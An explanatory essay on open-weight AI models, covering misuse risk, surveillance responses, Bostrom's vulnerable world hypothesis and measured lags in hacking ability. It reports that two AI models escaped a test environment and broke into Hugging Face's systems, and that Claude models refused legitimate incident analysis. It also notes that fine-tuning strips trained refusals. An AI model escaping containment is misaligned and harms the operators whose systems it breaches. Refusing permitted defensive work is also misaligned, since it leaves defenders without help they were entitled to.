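# Open AI Models and Societal Resilience: Avoiding a Choice Between Catastrophic Misuse and Crackdowns or Surveillance

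## What changes once a model's weights are public?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it acquired in training, so anyone can download, run and modify it. A closed model's developer keeps the weights private, so other people can use the model only through the developer's service. Claude, from the American company Anthropic, and OpenAI's main GPT models are closed, while the Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI are open-weight. The two kinds differ in who can decide, now and in the future, what people may do with the model, though they look much alike to a person typing a question.

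### Weights and the machines that run them

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns the tokens of a request into numbers, combines them with its weights through many multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for each possible next token. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly, first until the model predicts a huge body of text well and then until it answers the way its developer wants. The trained weights are a file of numbers, and anyone who has that file has most of what the developer paid for. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

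Copying a model whose weights are public is cheap, but running it takes expensive hardware. The weights of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to the chip maker AMD, and would fit on an ordinary external drive. To run the model, however, the weights have to be held in the fast memory of specialised chips (GPUs). *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates the hardware cost for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, at early 2025 prices. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 405 gigabytes, while a single Nvidia H100 chip holds 80. The paper puts the minimum at eight chips costing about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the server and electricity. The largest models are now several times bigger, and the download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion weights. Chips also hold more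 than they did, and AMD has run Kimi K3 on one machine with eight of its own. People who can't afford such a machine can rent one from a cloud company.

At the other end of the range, a model with 8 billion weights runs on a personal computer. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, produced one of that size by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Small models are weaker. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the leader on a widely used index of ability, and the best for a single GPU scores twenty-three points below, while only three points separated the best open model of any size from the closed leader. Yet people mostly download small models. Models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for publishing open models,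 and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's Chinese news article *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. Automated systems that repeatedly fetch the same small file probably inflate the 83% figure, so it is a poor guide to which models people rely on.

### Between a company's service and open source

Developers can allow different degrees of access to a model. They may keep it entirely to themselves, offer it through a chat application, or let customers' programs send it requests. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a closed model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour. The company still holds the weights and can refuse a fine-tuning request. When a model is open-weight, users have the weights and can fine-tune the model without asking anyone.

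Many people call such models "open source", which overstates what most developers release. Open-source software comes with its source code, the readable text that programmers use to rebuild and alter the program. The nearest equivalent for a model would be its training data and training code, and most developers withhold at least part of these. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the account of training data required by the accepted definition of open source. A few research groups do release all of it; Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, names Ai2 and EleutherAI among them. The missing parts matter a good deal to scientists studying why a model behaves as it does, but hardly at all to someone who only wants to run or change it, so the weights are what matter for questions of misuse.

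Most releases carry a licence, and some licences forbid particular uses, but these bans do little to deter people who don't fear a lawsuit. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes that their licence expressly prohibited.

By December 2026, capable open-weight models were plentiful, and many of the strongest came from China. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models, about three months behind publicly available closed models. The other large Chinese developers are Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek and Z.ai (GLM). The French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Amazon released Ergo, now the leading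 American open model, on 1 December (Amazon, 2026). Nvidia, Meta and Thinking Machines Lab also publish weights.

### The developer's controls before and after release

A company that serves a closed model can use several safeguards to make it harder for customers to get harmful results. Releasing the model's weights does not affect all of these safeguards in the same way.

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as help making a nerve agent. These refusals are part of the weights, so a downloaded copy still has them at first. But anyone with a copy can fine-tune it until the refusals disappear, and Özcan and colleagues judge the cost and effort to be minimal. They add that even well-meaning users can weaken refusals by accident while fine-tuning for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often miss the change. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning,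 so far with partial success.

Filters are separate programs on the company's servers that scan each request and answer and block what looks dangerous. The model works without them. A developer can publish a filter alongside an open model, but a person who means harm will leave it switched off.

Monitoring also depends on the developer hosting the model. A company that receives every request can notice that one customer has spent a week asking about the control systems of water plants, and can close the account. When the model runs on a private machine, the developer receives no requests and has no account to close. Solaiman and colleagues describe such use as less monitorable or not monitorable at all.

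Developers of closed models can also fix mistakes after release. If someone finds a way around the model's refusals, the company can change the model or the filters on its servers, and every customer gets the fix at once. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version but, as Bengio and colleagues observe, cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt it. Honest users may well update, but people who want to misuse the model have good reason to keep the old version.

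Finally, a company can withdraw a closed model by switching it off. The closest equivalent for an open model is a takedown, in which Hugging Face or a similar site deletes the files. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, who may not look elsewhere. But a takedown does not remove copies on private disks or other sites, and a single surviving copy is enough to make the model available to everyone again.

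The developer's loss of control is permanent because a copy of the weights is exact, does not wear out and works without any contact with its maker. Neither the developer nor a later law can recall the copies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in an early explainer that a model, once opened, "cannot later be closed or effectively contained". The developer therefore has to take any precautions before release. Moonshot, for example, cut hacking data before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

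In practice, the difference between open and closed models is somewhat smaller. Many people use open models through a hosting company, which can filter and record their use or ban them, much as a closed model's developer does. Users of the largest models are especially likely to do this because the hardware is expensive, though they can move to another host or to their own machine. The controls on closed models are also imperfect. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get around developers' safeguards at a high rate. Closed weights could also be stolen, although they knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. Release therefore removes an imperfect set of controls, and how much danger that adds depends on what people could already do with closed models, the internet and other existing tools. This added danger is usually called marginal risk. Bengio and colleagues warn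 that it is hard to estimate, and that a series of small increases, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large one.

### What openness provides

Users gain the control that the developer gives up, and most of the benefits of openness follow from that. A hospital can run a model on its own machines without sending patients' records to another company. It can also keep the same version for as long as it likes, whereas the provider of a closed model may change or retire it even if a customer's work depends on it. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) also cites speed and reliability, since a rescue drone has to navigate without waiting for a distant server and keep navigating if it loses its connection.

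Users can also adapt an open model to needs that its developer never considered or could not profit from, such as drafting legal documents or working in a minority language. According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's own report, people have built more than 170,000 models on Qwen alone. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. It also describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language that has almost no commercial market. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them, so not everything in an "open" project is necessarily free for all.

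Lower price is the easiest benefit to measure, though the saving varies widely. Z.ai's list price for GLM-5.2 is $4.40 per million output tokens, against $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and 凤凰网 reports that GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5 in a test of web page design. Hugging Face says leading open models cost about a tenth as much as closed ones in some uses. The discount is smaller among the top models, where Mozilla found the best open model selling at 60% of the leading closed model's price. Users who run models themselves pay for machines and staff instead. In Mozilla's survey of developers, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and the obstacle respondents named most often was infrastructure cost.

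Cheap open models put pressure on the closed companies, and Brookings argues that without them a handful of firms would hold too much power over the economy and over their own regulation. Open models also make countries less dependent on each other. A foreign supplier or its government can cut off a closed service, but because a release can't be undone, a model that customers have already downloaded will keep working. A Swiss public consortium went further and trained a national model on public supercomputers, then published the weights, data and code. Most users of open models still depend on someone else for the next version. 华尔街见闻 reports that even in the United States, most of the open models above 100 billion weights that appeared in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones.

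Public weights let outside researchers examine the calculations behind a model's answers, alter them to see what happens, and repeat a colleague's experiment on exactly the same model. Outsiders who can only send requests to a closed model see just its answers. Public weights also let more people search for flaws, which makes finding them more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

The same freedom can help defenders. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a closed-off test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff first asked Claude models to help analyse the intrusion, but the models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. The staff then turned to a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which, according to Brookings, gave them valuable help in working out what had happened. This single case shows that refusals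 can hinder defenders, but not how often they do.

The evidence for the overall benefits of open-weight models is weaker than the enthusiasm for them suggests. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what these models contribute to the economy, so they reasoned from related fields. For instance, one econometric study estimates that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national incomes in the long run. That makes a large gain from open models plausible, but the estimate does not cover the models themselves.

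### Misuse and resilience

Misuse means a person or group deliberately using a model to cause harm, as distinct from the model acting harmfully by itself. Bengio and colleagues allow that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the added risk if it is too weak to be dangerous. Much of the good that open models do comes from such models, including the cassava model. The decision is harder for the most capable models, and the Hugging Face incident suggests that these have benefits that a small model could not provide.

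Resilience is a society's capacity to prevent, withstand and recover from harm once a dangerous capability is widely available. Firms that make DNA to order add to resilience when they check every order for sequences from dangerous germs, as does a company that has rehearsed its response to a cyberattack. These measures work whichever model the attacker used. No single measure is reliable, so advocates recommend defence in depth, which means using several different layers of protection so that an attack that gets past one can still fail at the next.

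Governments may not want to wait for those layers, and could instead restrict who may have powerful models or monitor what people do with them. Either approach, taken far enough, would destroy much of the privacy and independence that draw people to open models. How can a society keep these benefits without accepting either catastrophic misuse or pervasive control?

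## Why might misuse of open models lead to crackdowns or surveillance?

People who fear the misuse of open models and people who fear government control of them often argue as opponents, but one line of reasoning connects the two fears. If open models let a few people do enormous damage, that damage, or the prospect of it, gives governments a reason to control everybody else. Written out in full, the argument has six steps:

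1. AI models keep becoming more capable, including at hacking and biological research.
2. Each capability gets cheaper after it first appears and spreads to more people, and open models speed this up.
3. Some people want to cause mass harm and will use whatever tools they can get.
4. Existing defences cannot reliably stop them.
5. A single success could be so destructive that no society would tolerate the risk.
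6. Therefore the state will have to restrict access to the models or watch what everyone does.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner sets out a similar argument in five steps. She accepts that AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that a single attack could kill thousands or millions. She rejects the conclusion that managing the danger requires strict nonproliferation, a lasting effort to keep dangerous models from spreading to more people. In her view, a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang states that conclusion most clearly. It proposes tracking advanced chips, locking down the weights of dangerous models and building in safeguards.

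Her objection starts from the fact that matching any fixed level of ability costs less each year, even though training the world's best model costs more. A government that cares only about the most capable models can concentrate on the few companies with the largest computing clusters, but one that wants to stop novices from making smallpox in a garage has to control a fixed level of ability that more people can reach each year.

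Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium and enrichment. At first, inspectors could track large uranium stocks and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to scrutinise anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become both more invasive and less effective, and she expects serious AI nonproliferation to be "ineffective and freedom-damaging" for the same reason.

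By this analogy, restriction can turn into surveillance. A government may begin by regulating a handful of firms, but if it keeps the same goal as the capability gets cheaper, it ends up watching a large part of the population. The analogy is weaker for attacks that need more than a model. A biological attack, for example, also requires materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Some of these may stay scarce or traceable after the model becomes free, so a government could monitor them instead.

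The spread of capabilities therefore makes misuse more likely and control harder. Some advocates of open models conclude from this that governments should leave the models alone. Toner replies that leaving them alone does nothing about the attacks. She proposes using the delay before a capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to strengthen society's defences.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel describe a shorter route to a crackdown in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. They warn that the dangers of open models may become clear only after a major misuse, which could quickly turn public opinion, so that "one misuse could end openness altogether". The attack would only have to frighten enough people to bring about a ban, even if it did not threaten civilisation and the ban did not work. The words "will have to" in the argument's conclusion therefore cover two claims, about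 what governments are likely to do and what they ought to do, and the evidence for each is different.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The most developed version of the argument is older than today's open models and concerns technology in general. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

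His main example is a world in which atomic bombs are easy to make. Real ones take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce, but suppose anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A ban on nuclear physics would fail because scientists elsewhere would rediscover the method. Governments would then try to confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and recruit informers, but many cities would still be destroyed.

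Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes. The world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake. People's motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

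Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population (more than 1.2 billion people today), or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Toner's argument covers attacks that kill thousands, so a government could face a very serious misuse problem even in a world that is not vulnerable in Bostrom's sense.

He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

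- Type 1 ("easy nukes"): mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilisation.
- Type 2a ("safe first strike"): states or other powerful actors gain strong incentives to use a devastating capability, for instance because whoever attacks first wins.
- Type 2b ("worse global warming"): a great many people each have an incentive to do slight damage, and together they cause a catastrophe.
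- Type 0 ("surprising strangelets"): a technology carries a hidden risk and causes devastation by accident, although the people using it meant no harm.

Misuse of open models by terrorists would fall under Bostrom's type 1 vulnerability, which depends on both how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. He imagines a world where five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear bomb, and thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could spend the year making a biological agent whose single release would kill billions, he expects civilisation to be destroyed within a few years. A biological capability could therefore reach his threshold while remaining fairly hard to use. Cyberattacks would probably have to be both frequent and very destructive to reach it. Bostrom notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological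 weapons, which is evidence that some groups want to cause mass harm.

Bostrom considers four ways of surviving once a vulnerability exists: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He thinks a general halt to invention is unrealistic and would be a disaster, though he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Changing motives would have to work on almost everyone. This leaves policing and global governance. Against type 1 threats, states would have to watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone preparing an attack (he imagines everybody wearing cameras and microphones), and some global authority would have to make sure no state opted out.

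People disagree about how far he recommends this. He says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He offers "no judgment" on whether the arguments for such surveillance and governance outweigh those against. He acknowledges dangers, including that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. He concludes that the hypothesis provides one reason in favour of these powers, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He says it might be prudent in practice to begin with narrower measures, such as tracking key biological materials.

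But Bostrom also argues against waiting for the danger to appear. A reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, while the warning might come only hours or days ahead. He therefore raises the possibility of building the system early and leaving it mostly unused, and admits that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". This suggestion goes further than describing a surveillance state, though he does not advocate one.

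Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, overstate Bostrom's position when they call extreme policing and surveillance his "preferred solution". Their main worry does not depend on that claim. They are concerned with "response risk", the harm that comes from the response to a danger, and fear that aspiring autocrats could use arguments like Bostrom's to subvert democratic institutions. They find little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They add that the organisations that run surveillance, such as powerful states and enormous technology firms, are often the ones that create the most dangerous technologies.

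They also doubt that stopping a technology is as hopeless as Bostrom suggests, and point to a 1976 convention against the hostile use of weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research. This precedent is of limited help for open models, because weather modification was a military programme that a few governments could agree to give up, whereas open models are useful to millions of people and anyone can copy them.

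In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed group. He proposes that totalitarian repression radicalises a significant fraction of the residual's members. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after suffering in China's Cultural Revolution. If he is right, harsh surveillance could create some of the attackers it is meant to catch, though a fictional example is not evidence of how many people would be radicalised this way. Ćirković also wants researchers to map possible technologies in advance, to find the black balls before anyone draws them. He presents both ideas as additions to Bostrom's programme.

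In the online discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a commenter objects that very good vaccines or protective equipment would deal with an engineered pandemic as well as mass surveillance would. Bostrom's definitions allow for this. He writes that a period of vulnerability ends when technology makes it reasonably affordable to prevent unacceptable damage. His four responses cover what a civilisation can do while it remains vulnerable, and good enough defences would end that vulnerability. He doubts that such defences will exist for every threat, and suggests that none may be possible against nuclear weapons.

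The libertarian philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) is also sceptical about defence. In *The Case for Tyranny*, he looks for the strongest argument against his own politics and reaches much the same conclusion as Bostrom. He argues that advancing technology lets people produce larger effects at lower cost, for evil as well as for good, until one person can cheaply destroy everything, and that among eight billion people somebody will want to. He considers tight control of the most dangerous technologies, then defensive technologies, but doubts that anyone could foresee every threat. Destroying things is also cheaper than protecting them. He recalls the American defence secretary Robert McNamara telling the Soviets that the United States would answer a missile shield by building more missiles, since these cost less than the means to stop them. The only option he sees left is to end privacy, and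 he closes by asking his readers for a better idea.

McNamara's threat was credible because the United States could afford the extra missiles. A terrorist group cannot outspend a national health service, so the Cold War example is little evidence of which of those two would win. Huemer's point about unforeseen threats is harder to answer, because a society can prepare only for attacks it has thought of, though those preparations may also stop some others.

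### The arithmetic of many attackers

The chance that somebody will eventually succeed depends on how many people try and how likely each is to succeed. Nobody knows either number for open models, but an invented example shows how they combine. Suppose that 10,000 people would attempt a mass attack, and that each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of success in any year, and so a 0.99999 chance of failure. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 10,000 fail in a given year is 0.99999 to the 10,000th power, or about 0.905, so the chance of at least one success is about 9.5% a year. The chance that they all fail for ten years is 0.905 to the tenth power, or about 0.37, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one success.

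If N attackers each have an annual chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in t years is 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt). When p is small, this is very close to 1 − e^(−Npt), which depends on the product of N and p, so dividing either by ten has the same effect.

| Attackers | Each one's yearly chance | At least one success in a year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
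| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Restricting access to models mainly reduces the number of capable attackers. Resilience reduces each attacker's chance of success or the damage from a successful attack, though the formula doesn't include damage. A tenfold reduction in either the number of attackers or their chance of success still leaves almost a one-in-ten chance of a successful attack per decade. If even one successful attack is intolerable, a society would want large reductions in both.

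Attackers' chances of success may not be independent, because those who use the same model and method may all succeed or fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a method works well enough to give each attacker a 1-in-10,000 chance of success per year, and a 90% chance that it doesn't work at all. The average attacker's chance is still 1 in 100,000 per year. But the chance of at least one success in ten years falls from 63% to about 10%, because the method probably fails for everyone. If it does work, about one attack is expected to succeed each year. Assuming independence can therefore overstate the chance of at least one disaster and understate the chance of several.

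A successful attack can also prompt others. Bostrom observes that after one attack with an easily made nuclear weapon, everyone would know it could be done, and more people would think of doing it. But a first attack may lead to better defences, so the net effect is uncertain.

The example also holds the chance of success constant for ten years, although the argument is based on models improving. If each attacker's chance doubled every year from the same starting point, the chance of at least one success would reach about 50% within three years and 78% within four.

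Attackers also differ in skill. Suppose that ten skilled attackers account for nine-tenths of the total danger and 9,990 novices for the rest, with the overall risk still about 9.5% a year. A restriction that stopped every novice and none of the skilled attackers would cut the number of attackers by 99.9%, but it would lower the yearly risk only to about 8.6%. If AI mainly helps novices do what only experts could do before, novices account for more of the danger, and the same restriction would reduce the risk much more. The value of restricting open models therefore depends heavily on how much of the danger comes from novices.

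Finally, the example treats the numbers as known, so halving the number of attackers roughly halves the yearly risk. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people willing to destroy civilisation, would reduce the risk from type 1 vulnerabilities by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation with a new technology. The number could be one or thousands, and he treats each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) as about equally likely. Halving the residual prevents devastation only if the number needed lies between half the present residual and all of it. That interval covers about 0.3 of a tenfold range, so the risk falls by about 10% if the uncertainty spans three such ranges and by about 5% if it spans six.

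The same reasoning applies to a defence that halves every attacker's chance of success. Modest improvements of either kind probably won't decide the outcome against a civilisation-ending threat of unknown size. They are more useful against smaller attacks, because preventing any one of them saves lives even if others succeed.

### Do attacks produce lasting controls?

The best-known evidence of how a state responds to a major attack comes from the United States after 11 September 2001. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks. Cremer and Kemp note that it allowed the indefinite detention of migrants without criminal prosecution, and they trace the present American surveillance network to it, including PRISM, the National Security Agency programme that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. PRISM came to rest on a different law, which Congress passed in 2008. This makes the link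 to the PATRIOT Act looser, but it also shows that the government's powers were still growing seven years after the attacks. Congress had given sixteen of the act's surveillance provisions an expiry date, and in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent.

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman (2004) feared that this would become a cycle, with each attack bringing panic and more repressive laws. He warned that four or five attacks on the scale of September 11 in half a century would be enough to devastate civil liberties by 2050.

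The economist Robert Higgs had already described the general pattern in his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*. He argued that the American government takes on new powers in a war or depression and gives up only some of them when the crisis ends, so it enters the next crisis with more power than it had before the last one. He attributed this partly to the agencies and legal precedents that outlive a crisis, and partly to a public that has grown used to a larger government.

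In *Accommodating Emergencies*, law professors Posner and Vermeule (2003) reject a legal version of this ratchet thesis, in which each emergency leaves the president or another executive with more power than before. They argue that its supporters have not identified a mechanism that lets executive power grow but stops it from shrinking. They find long-term changes in technology and population a more plausible explanation for the growth of executive power than a series of emergencies. They add that the thesis's supporters overlook possible trends in the opposite direction, such as the growth of individual rights.

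These objections are strong against the idea that every emergency must leave the state more powerful, but weaker against the more modest claim that some emergency powers last. That claim requires only that a legislature sometimes fails to repeal a power or renews it, as Congress did with most of the expiring provisions of the PATRIOT Act.

Governments have also rolled back some controls. Britain introduced compulsory identity cards as a wartime measure in 1939 and kept them after the war. In 1950 a driver named Clarence Willcock refused to show his to a policeman. He lost in court, but the judges criticised the use of a wartime power in peacetime, and the government abolished the cards in 1952. Congress also cut back part of the American system. The National Security Agency had used one section of the PATRIOT Act to collect records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. Congress ended that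 practice in 2015, two years after Snowden's disclosures, and let the section lapse in 2020.

Both retreats took years. The British cards were a visible nuisance, whereas most Americans learned of the telephone programme only through a leak. Secret monitoring may generally be harder to reverse because people don't know about it. We can't tell from these cases what would happen to open models. Taking away a tool that many firms and researchers already use would probably meet more resistance than giving the police new powers over suspected terrorists. But a crackdown can start without an attack, since the moves against open models in 2026 did not follow a catastrophe.

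Judging by this history, a major attack would very probably bring new controls quickly, and some of them would probably last. The history does not show that the controls would grow without limit.

### Would the controls be justified?

Predicting that controls will come does not justify them. Supporters of a control would have to show that it lowers the risk, that the reduction is worth the loss of freedom, and that a milder measure would not work as well. Similarly, Vermeule (2008) accepts that executives usually gain authority in an emergency, but asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them.

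Panic is a common reason for thinking that governments gain too much power in emergencies. Replying to Mark Tushnet's response to their article, *Issues of Method in Analyzing the Policy Response to Emergencies* (2004), Posner and Vermeule argued that public support for security measures after September 11 might reflect a simple recalculation. The attack had shown that better security could save thousands of lives rather than the hundreds people had expected, so accepting a moderate loss of liberty could be reasonable. Vermeule has also argued that people can panic about their own government. History News Network's *Libertarian Panics* explains that memorable abuses, such as the internment of Japanese Americans after Pearl Harbor, may lead people to overestimate the danger from their government, just as a memorable attack may lead them to overestimate the danger from terrorists.

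Even evidence that the public is calm would not show that the controls work. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency provisions had higher death tolls, even after the researchers accounted for severity. This may mean that emergency powers do harm, or that badly prepared governments rely on them more. Either way, the finding does not support the assumption that stronger powers bring more safety.

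Governments could restrict open models more than the risk justifies, or less. Suppose a terrorist kills several hundred people with the help of an open model, when a closed model or an ordinary web search would have helped just as much. The marginal risk from the open model was close to zero, so a ban on such models would not have prevented the attack, but a frightened public might still demand one. Now suppose a model puts a pandemic within reach of small groups, but no attack has happened yet. Strict limits on that model might be impossible to pass even though they would be easy to justify. Bostrom writes that without spectacular warnings, the will to take strong preventive action may never appear.

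## How soon do dangerous capabilities reach open models?

A society can prepare for misuse only if it has some warning. It currently gets that warning because new capabilities usually appear in closed models months before they reach open ones. Toner calls this interval the adaptation buffer. It runs roughly from when a capability appears at the frontier (in the most capable models of the time) until it is widely available, though a good forecast can start it earlier. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases of new capabilities, and testers can do so by recognizing sooner which capabilities are coming.

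The buffer can also end abruptly, because a model can become more capable after its release. Toner mentions that somebody might find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, has measured smaller gains from scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and split a job into parts. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that the best scaffolding of late 2024 raised success on a software engineering test by almost 40%.

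### The falling cost of a fixed ability

Toner argues against nonproliferation by distinguishing frontier targets, the best models of the time, from fixed-capability targets, particular abilities that a model of any age might provide. She thinks limits on chip exports could help with frontier targets, because a frontier developer may need hundreds of thousands of chips, but that they can't stop someone from stacking eight chips in a basement.

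Data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, show how quickly the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls. The group combines many tests into one index of ability and estimates the computation used to train some of the models. GPT-4 scored about 126 in 2023 and took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Grok 4, a closed model that the American company xAI released in July 2025, scored 147 and took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶, about 24 times as many. Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026 with about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, fewer than GPT-4. Grok 4 used an unusually large amount of computation for its score, so OpenAI's GPT-5 is a fairer comparison. It scored 150 in August 2025, and Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it less than six months later with about an eleventh of the computation.

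These ratios are rough, and Epoch AI labels its estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. Part of the saving may come from distilling closed models. The American science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder. If he is right, a developer with no closed model to distill would have to spend more than Moonshot did to train a model as capable as Kimi.

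People who download the finished model pay only to run it. Toner writes that work that once required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Researchers usually report lags for the largest open models, which need a server, so these figures understate the wait for someone who has only a laptop and wants to avoid hosting companies.

### AISI's measurement of July 2026

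The best evidence about the delay concerns hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two candidates for the most capable open model at hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It looked for earlier closed models that had performed about as well and counted the months between releases.

One part of the study used 70 tasks that each tested a narrow skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February, at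 all four levels of difficulty. V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI had picked the 70 tasks from a set of 96 so that it could compare them with older results, and the same models matched each other on the full set.

The other part was a single long attack on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The network has about twenty machines, and an attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert twenty hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. Together with the results on the narrow tasks, this gives the study's main finding, a lag of 4 to 7 months. AISI's unpublished tests of open models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

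That range describes the best open model. V4-Pro lagged by more than seven months on the simulated network. It did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the leading closed model even when it was released.

The open models were cheaper to run. At list prices, 100 million tokens on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro also got less far, so the narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time give a better cost comparison. On those, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5, about 45 times less. AISI ran the open models through other hosting companies, so actual costs may differ.

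AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the results on narrow tasks because it has only a few such networks. When a model stalls halfway, the testers can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long job. The network also had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success on it is little evidence that a model could break into a well-defended company. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also warned that the lag can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the jump that closed models made in April 2026.

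Other estimates differ by a few months. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in hacking, four months behind, in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It placed the model level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in overall ability, six months behind. Epoch AI finds the opposite pattern, with a longer lag in hacking than in overall ability. It once put the average overall lag at three months, and its later figure, for the period since January 2026, is four. For hacking alone, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at six to seven months, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the best open model. The evaluators disagree even about whether open models are further behind in hacking or in overall ability, so a two-month difference between estimates probably reflects the choice of tests.

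### Did the capabilities of April 2026 arrive on time?

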